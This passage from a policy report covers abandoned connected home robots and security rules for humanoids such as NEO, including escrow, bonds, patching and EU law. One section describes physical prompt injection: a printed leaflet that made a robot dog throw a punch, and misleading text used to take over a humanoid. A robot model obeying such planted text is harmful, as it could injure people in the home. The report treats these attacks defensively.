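| What happened to the company | Vorwerk closed it in May 2023 | Picea bought it in January 2026 | Embodied announced its closure in December 2024 |
| Warning before the cloud closed | About six weeks | The cloud stayed open | Under two months |
| What still works | Cleaning at the press of a button | No announced loss of functions | Robots updated in time, with a home server |
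| Compensation | A new robot for some European buyers | None needed | No general refunds |
| Who can supply new firmware | Vorwerk, which has announced no plan to | iRobot | No company has taken this on |

### Remedies for abandoned robots

Publishing the date when support ends is the cheapest remedy, but many buyers still aren't given one. In 2024, FTC staff checked the product pages of 184 connected devices and could not find the length of software support for 163. The EU and Britain require a date for security updates, but owners also need one for the cloud functions they are paying for. Owners of Neato robots had such a promise and lost the service anyway. A date is useful only if customers can claim compensation when the company fails to meet it, but an insolvent company may have nothing left to pay them.

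From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will also require a manufacturer that is closing to inform the authorities and, as far as possible, its users in advance. This notice could give families more time than Embodied did at first, but the Act doesn't oblige the company to leave them working software.

A final update that enables local control would do much more. OpenMoxie shows that even a company running out of money can produce one, at least when its engineers are willing. A company in better financial shape could build local control before the first sale and avoid an emergency project when its cloud closes. Owners should be able to install the update from a phone or memory stick after the servers close. The update also needs a proper login, because an abandoned robot that obeys any device on the home network would be easier to attack, even if it were easier to use.

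Local control doesn't fix flaws that researchers find later, so someone also needs the source code. Under an escrow arrangement, the manufacturer deposits its code with an independent organisation, which releases it if the company closes or stops supporting the robot. The deposit must include the server software and the tools for building firmware, and someone should test it regularly by building a working update from it. The company also has to clear the rights to other firms' code in advance, because this is difficult afterwards, as Vorwerk's refusal shows.

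If the escrow organisation published the secret signing key in the deposit, anyone could sign malicious firmware for every robot that still trusted it. The organisation could instead give the key to one approved maintainer, or use it once to sign an update that lets owners install their own keys. The recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act encourage manufacturers to consider releasing source code when support ends, either to the public or to a company that will take over support, but don't require it.

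To pay for that work, a manufacturer could buy insurance or deposit a bond when it sells each robot. If continued support costs C a year for T years and the company has sold N robots, the bond must be C × T ÷ N per robot. Suppose a small team and its servers cost €1 million a year for five years. A company with 500,000 robots would need to set aside €10 for each, but one with 10,000 would need €500. The bond would burden start-ups most, and they are also the most likely to close.

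Pooled insurance would spread that cost, although insurers would have few past failures to base prices on, and careful companies might pay for careless ones. EU waste law offers a precedent. When producers of household electronics put a product on the market, they must guarantee funding for its disposal, which they can do through a collective scheme, insurance or a blocked bank account. A robot maker in the EU therefore already has to fund the recycling of its machines in case it closes, but it doesn't have to fund patches for the robots people are still using.

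A bond to fund maintenance after the maker has gone would probably cost more than it was worth for every cheap vacuum, because owners can disconnect the machine and keep using it. A bond is easier to justify for a heavy mower with its own cellular connection, or for a companion robot that does nothing without a server. Makers of those products should also place the source code and signing keys in escrow, because even a funded maintainer could do little for owners without them.

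## Extending the rules to more capable home robots

A robot vacuum can often still clean at the press of a button after its manufacturer stops supporting it. A humanoid robot is harder to use without that support, because a learned model controls how it moves and a person at the manufacturer may take over when the model fails. The current rules on disclosure and patching fit ordinary software best, and they don't fully cover the model or the human operator.

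### NEO and its remote operators

1X, a robotics company in California, is selling a humanoid called NEO for household chores. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) lists the price as $20,000, or $499 a month. The robot weighs 30 kilograms, can lift 68, and connects by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G. 1X promised that NEO would open the door to guests from its first day and gain abilities with each software update. The owner can book a 1X employee to guide NEO remotely through a chore it doesn't know.

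Customers ordered 10,000 NEO robots in five days, according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026). In April 2026 the first robots off the production line were going to 1X's own staff for testing at home. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that 1X planned its first private deliveries by the end of the year. In late October the Russian magazine Computerra described NEO as on sale but still controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. No public report seems to confirm a delivery to a paying customer by early December. Tesla's Optimus is further off, and *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) cites the hands, durability and AI as reasons for the delay.

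Most humanoid robots are still used outside homes. In April, IDC (2026) put over 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments worldwide in the first half of the year. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* cites Counterpoint's third-quarter figure of over 16,000, which brings the 2026 total so far to more than 38,000. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 for the first half, according to GDN Online. None of these shipment figures separates out households. If 1X fills its first 10,000 orders, homes will quickly become a substantial part of the market.

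The word "guide" understates how much the operators matter for security. According to The Jerusalem Post, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, acknowledged that remote workers would do most of the chores at first. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* explains that operators see and hear through the robot. Owners can use an app to decide when an operator may connect, blur the people in the picture, and mark rooms as off limits. Shapiro (2025), in *1X’s NEO Home Robot Launches*, written with ChatGPT's help, adds that the owner must approve each session and that lights on the robot's ears change colour while an operator is connected.

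These are better terms than Yarbo's owners had, but they leave unclear whether the robot itself checks the owner's approval or relies on 1X's servers to do it. If it relies on the servers, a permission error like DJI's could connect an operator, or an intruder, to the wrong house. Blurring raises the same question, because if it happens on a server, the clear video has already left the home. An intruder who controlled the ear lights could also leave them unchanged, much as an intruder could delete the camera warning on an Ecovacs vacuum. Børnich accepts that a breach is always possible.

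1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before the launch, mainly covers the company's website and orders. It doesn't mention video from a robot, and the only contact it gives is an address for privacy questions. According to 1X's FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), the company uses data from household tasks to improve NEO, doesn't sell it, and lets owners opt out. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer, told TechRadar that once a company has trained a model on someone's sensitive data, the effect is "virtually impossible to completely unwind". An owner who opts out after training may therefore get the recordings deleted but not what the model learned from them.

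Neither the launch announcement nor the policy gives an address for vulnerability reports or a date when security updates end. No general American law requires either. 1X plans to sell in other countries from 2027, and Britain would require both if NEO were sold there. The Cyber Resilience Act's support duty would not apply to a NEO that entered the EU market before 11 December 2027.

An operator who opens a drawer out of curiosity has misused access that the owner granted. That is a matter for employment and data-protection law, and a vulnerability report would not help much. If the drawer was in a room the owner had marked off limits, the robot also has a flaw, and the disclosure rules apply.

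### A flaw with no faulty line

Someone writes the instructions in a conventional program, so when DJI's servers failed to check who owned a robot, an engineer could find where the check belonged and add it. In a learned model, training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the model usually turns camera images and a request into suitable movements. An engineer cannot find one place to add a rule such as "ignore writing on leaflets", because no single weight represents it.

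This also makes the robots useful, since nobody could write separate rules for every kitchen. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model as a milestone in April 2025 because it could work in unfamiliar surroundings. But nobody can test a robot in every kitchen, and a model may behave well in thousands of them and fail in one because of its combination of light, clutter and a particular poster.

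VicOne demonstrated such a failure at a security conference in Taiwan in 2026. Its researchers had trained a robot dog to form a heart with its front legs when it saw a photograph of a smiling woman, and to take a fighting pose when it saw a photograph of a boxer. When a researcher placed a leaflet with printed text over part of the woman's photograph, the dog threw a punch. Nobody had altered its software or connected to it. The model had treated words in the scene as relevant to what it should do.

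The demonstration shows that printed text can change a robot's physical action, which is worse than changing a chatbot's answer. It doesn't show how common the weakness is, because VicOne trained the model itself and gave it only a few actions to choose from. A commercial humanoid might have better defences, or might never choose between hugging and punching. However, misleading text also helped Qu, Xu and Xiao take over a Unitree G1, which is some evidence that robots on sale can be vulnerable too.

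An attacker can carry out this kind of attack from far away by sending a leaflet through the post, whereas a Bluetooth attacker has to be near the house. VicOne's chief executive, Max Cheng, gives the example of a newspaper advertisement that looks harmless to the family but works as a command to their robot.

Retraining can bring an old flaw back. Suppose a manufacturer trains its model on thousands of leaflets until the model ignores them. Six months later it trains the model to read recipe cards, and the robot becomes more attentive to printed text in general. The engineers have unknowingly undone the earlier fix, and they may find out only if they kept the old leaflets and tested the new model on them.

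### Does a model flaw count, and can a CVE record describe it?

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition doesn't require a faulty line of code, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that a susceptibility to leaflets, like that of VicOne's robot dog, falls outside the law.

The line between a vulnerability and an ordinary mistake is harder to draw. If a humanoid robot misjudges a glass and drops it, nobody has exploited anything, and the fault belongs under product-safety law. If the robot drops the glass because of the slogan on a child's T-shirt, there is still no attacker, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness. The sensible course is to treat the second case as a vulnerability from the start, because waiting until someone exploits it would gain nothing.

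From December 2027, manufacturers may not sell robots with known exploitable flaws in the EU. If every current AI model can be misled by some text or images, a literal reading of this rule would keep every robot that uses one off the market. Regulators are unlikely to want that. They will probably have to accept a model with known weaknesses if the rest of the robot prevents those weaknesses from causing serious harm, and then decide how much evidence of this a manufacturer must provide.

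CVE records can cover part of this, because a manufacturer can give its AI models version numbers, as it does its firmware. But hardly anyone files such records. Cheng told iThome that attacks on sensors have almost no CVE records and that flaws in models have no tracking system either. One type of robot middleware, he noted, had 13 CVE records in a single month.

Part of the reason may be that a model flaw is hard to define precisely. A given software version either accepts commands without a password or doesn't, but a robot might follow printed text in 2% of scenes with one version and 0.1% with the next, and a vulnerability record has no field for that rate. If two people report different leaflets that a robot followed, they may have found one flaw or two. If robots eventually learn separately in each home, two machines with the same version number could also behave differently. 1X says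 that NEO will develop new skills with use, though these may come mainly through updates that every robot receives.

A workable vulnerability record could name the model version, the kind of input, the resulting action and the test that revealed the flaw. It should leave out the exact image or wording, because publishing that would disclose the attack itself.

### What "fixed" would mean

When a company patches a robot's AI model, it can show only that failures have become rarer in the scenes it tested, whereas a company that adds a missing password check can show that the robot now refuses connections without a password.

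If a robot fails in a fraction p of scenes, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3 ÷ n. A manufacturer that runs 3,000 varied scenes without a failure can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. If 10,000 robots each meet 100 new scenes a day, there could still be about 1,000 failures a day. An attacker could raise the failure rate further by looking for scenes that cause failures.

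Retraining alone is therefore a poor way to fix a dangerous flaw. The robot also needs ordinary software outside the model that limits what the model can make the robot do. For example, a separate controller could cap the speed and force of an arm whenever a person is within reach, regardless of how the model interprets a leaflet. That controller would be small enough to test thoroughly, and if it had a bug, engineers could find the faulty line. The model would still misread the leaflet, but the arm would move slowly and with little force.

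A robot limited to pushing gently may be unable to help someone out of a chair. The controller also has to detect where people are, and if it uses the same cameras and a similar model, one leaflet might cause errors in both. A sensor that detects contact or distance directly would be better.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to fix flaws "without delay". Under that duty, a manufacturer could reasonably tighten such a limit within days and take months to retrain the model. It should describe the flaw as contained during those months, and call it fixed only once the new model has passed the tests that the old one failed. The manufacturer then has to keep running those tests on every later version.

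### Testing a fix on a machine with arms

A bad patch for a humanoid robot may change how it carries a kettle, which is more dangerous than draining a phone's battery. NEO avoids that particular risk because, according to Shapiro, 1X has disabled cooking for safety. But the robot can still carry 25 kilograms, so a bad patch could injure a toddler in the same room.

Developers can test a robot in far more scenes in simulation than on real machines. VicOne (2026) argues that such testing "must become a standard part of robotics development" and that developers should repeat it whenever models, sensors or control software change. The attacks in its free simulator extension include misleading images and tampered models. The advice is sound, although VicOne sells a fuller version of the same service.

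Simulated scenes leave out much of a real home, though, such as wet floors, reflections and the way a child grabs a robot's hand. VicOne developed its scenarios using a contest that involved Reachy Mini and LeKiwi, according to The Robot Report's *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension* (2026). Both robots are small, so results from them are little help in predicting how a 30-kilogram humanoid will fall. After simulation, a manufacturer would still need to try the patch on real robots with weights and dummies, then in the homes of consenting staff. 1X already has such homes for NEO.

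Hardware changes make patching more work, because a company must test every patch on each version that reaches customers. 1X says it took its latest version from computer design to walking in a month, compared with a year for the first.

### Should an unpatched robot stop?

Owners of a vacuum with a leaking camera can decide for themselves what to do. The recall test suggested for Yarbo's mower is whether it can move dangerously in a way that a person beside it can't reliably stop. That test also works for a humanoid, except that an attacker may not need a connection.

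Even then, a complete stop should be the last resort. A manufacturer could first switch off the affected ability, as 1X has done with cooking, or suspend remote sessions, or keep the robot from moving while children are present. An owner with a disability may depend on the robot for meals or medicine and could be harmed more by losing it than by a flaw that nobody has exploited.

An attacker who gained the power to stop robots remotely could halt the whole fleet, including robots on stairs. The manufacturer should therefore be able to request a safe stop, in which the robot puts down what it is holding and sits. The owner should be able to overrule the request after a plain warning. There is a case for denying the owner that choice when a flaw endangers visitors or neighbours, but a regulator should decide, because a manufacturer might use the power to retire old models.

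### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, deals with model flaws more directly than the security laws do. It requires makers of high-risk AI systems to guard, where appropriate, against manipulated training data and against inputs designed to make a model err, such as VicOne's leaflet. High-risk systems also need risk management, automatic logs, and human oversight that includes a stop button or something similar.

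Whether a home robot is high-risk depends mainly on other product laws. Under the text adopted in 2024, an AI system is high-risk if certain EU laws require an outside assessment of a product and the system is either that product or a safety component of it. These laws cover machinery, toys and radio equipment, among other products. A humanoid whose self-learning model performs a safety function would probably qualify through machinery law. An ordinary robot vacuum probably would not, because its maker can usually assess it alone.

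The 2024 text applies these duties to products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Lawmakers also debated whether the Act should cover machinery directly or only through the machinery regulation. A company preparing a humanoid for Europe needs to check the amended text as well as the original.

For high-risk robots, the AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents, generally within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. Serious harm to health or property counts even if no one acted maliciously, so this would cover an accidental injury that the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty does not. Neither duty would apply if a robot accidentally threw a punch and hit nothing.

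The AI Act could also make retraining easier to manage. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the manufacturer planned and assessed beforehand don't require a new assessment. This is practical, but it relies on the manufacturer to predict what retraining will do. A high-risk robot that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's, so a weak reading of the Cyber Resilience Act would lower the security required under both laws.

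Some parts of the AI Act apply to home robots whether or not they are high-risk. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people in ways likely to cause significant harm, which could matter for companion robots. Since August 2026, people who deal directly with an AI system must be told that it is one, unless this is obvious. With NEO, a guest may instead assume that the robot opened the door by itself when a person in California was controlling it, and the Act doesn't require anyone to correct that. Data-protection law may require this, but a guest would learn little from a light on the robot's ears.

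### Proposals for new duties

Several of the ideas below exist in voluntary or partial form. The proposal to make each one a binding duty is an inference from the cases and from how learned models fail.

| Proposal | What exists or has an advocate | What the cases suggest adding |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss reports | The Cyber Resilience Act allows voluntary ones | A duty for robots that can injure people |
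| Shared incident records | OECD and the Robotic Hacking Community keep separate databases | One entry that links an event, its cause and the fix |
| Hardware switches | The AI Act requires a way to stop high-risk systems | Camera and motor switches that software can't override |
| Staged updates with rollback | Common practice for phones and apps | A duty for updates that affect movement |
| Support for the robot's physical life | The Cyber Resilience Act considers expected use | Support periods based on durability tests |
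| Repeated simulation tests | VicOne recommends them | A duty to repeat them after each retraining |

A near miss might be a robot arm that stops a few centimetres from a child's face. The United States has collected confidential reports of near misses in aviation since the 1970s and gives pilots who file them some protection from penalties. Robot makers could object that nobody agrees on what a near miss is, that they would have to file thousands of trivial reports, and that lawyers could later use each report against them. Limiting the reporting duty to cases in which the safety controller overrode the model would partly answer the first two objections, because the robot can count those cases automatically.

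Investigating an incident with a more capable home robot would require a record of what happened just before it. In 2017, the robotics researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry a device similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, which they called an ethical black box. In a home, such a recorder would hold video of the family. To limit the intrusion, it could keep a few seconds around each incident, encrypted on the robot, and release them only with the owner's consent or a court order.

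Shared records would help regulators see when three brands use the same model and have the same weakness. But a poor entry can mislead, as the OECD's entry on the Yarbo demonstration did. Someone would have to pay people to check the entries, and manufacturers would want a chance to correct them but should not be able to veto them.

Hardware switches are the easiest idea to explain to a buyer. A shutter over the camera works even if an intruder controls the software. NEO needs its cameras to navigate, however, so closing the shutter should also make the robot sit down. A switch that cuts the motors could be dangerous, because a humanoid may collapse. If the centre of mass of a 30-kilogram robot drops 75 centimetres, the fall releases about 220 joules, nearly as much as Sabouri calculated for a running robot dog. The motor switch should therefore trigger a controlled descent, with a separate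 emergency stop for when falling is the lesser harm. Both add cost, and a person pinned down by the robot can't reach a switch on its back.

With staged updates, the manufacturer sends a patch to a few robots first and watches for trouble. If it starts with 100 robots for a week, and the patch causes a dangerous movement on average once every 1,000 robot-days, the chance of seeing that movement at least once is 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 50%. Staging therefore catches common faults much better than rare ones. It also leaves the other robots exposed while attackers study the patch, so a server-side block or a tighter force limit should go to all robots at once.

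Rollback, which returns a robot to its previous software, is valuable when a new model behaves badly, but it can also restore an old vulnerability, as resetting a Yarbo might. Manufacturers could prevent this by allowing rollback of the model but not of the security software. The robot must be designed to support this, so the feature is worth requiring before sale.

A support period tied to the robot's physical lifetime would suit expensive machines. Shapiro reports that NEO buyers get updates at no extra charge, but gives no end date. 1X says that its reliability laboratory has run more than 20 million cycles, so the company should be able to estimate how long the joints last. Regulators could ask for those results and reject a five-year support period for a robot that is likely to last ten years.

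The best objection to requiring updates for a robot's whole working life is that a robot built in 2026 may not have the computing power to run a model written in 2034, and no patch will change that. A fair rule would let the manufacturer freeze the model and stop adding abilities, but require it to keep repairing the connections, operator access and safety controller until the robot's body wears out. 1X already has a better incentive to maintain subscribers' robots. After 40 months at $499 a month, a subscriber has paid about as much as a buyer, and 1X keeps getting paid only while the robot is fit to use.

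Rules designed around one robot body may also fail to account for the next product. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a NEO head without a body that would sit on a mantelpiece and control the home. Like a smart speaker, the head alone would probably face stricter assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act than the whole robot. A category based on physical capability, such as lifting 68 kilograms beside a child, would apply the stricter assessment to the robot with arms.
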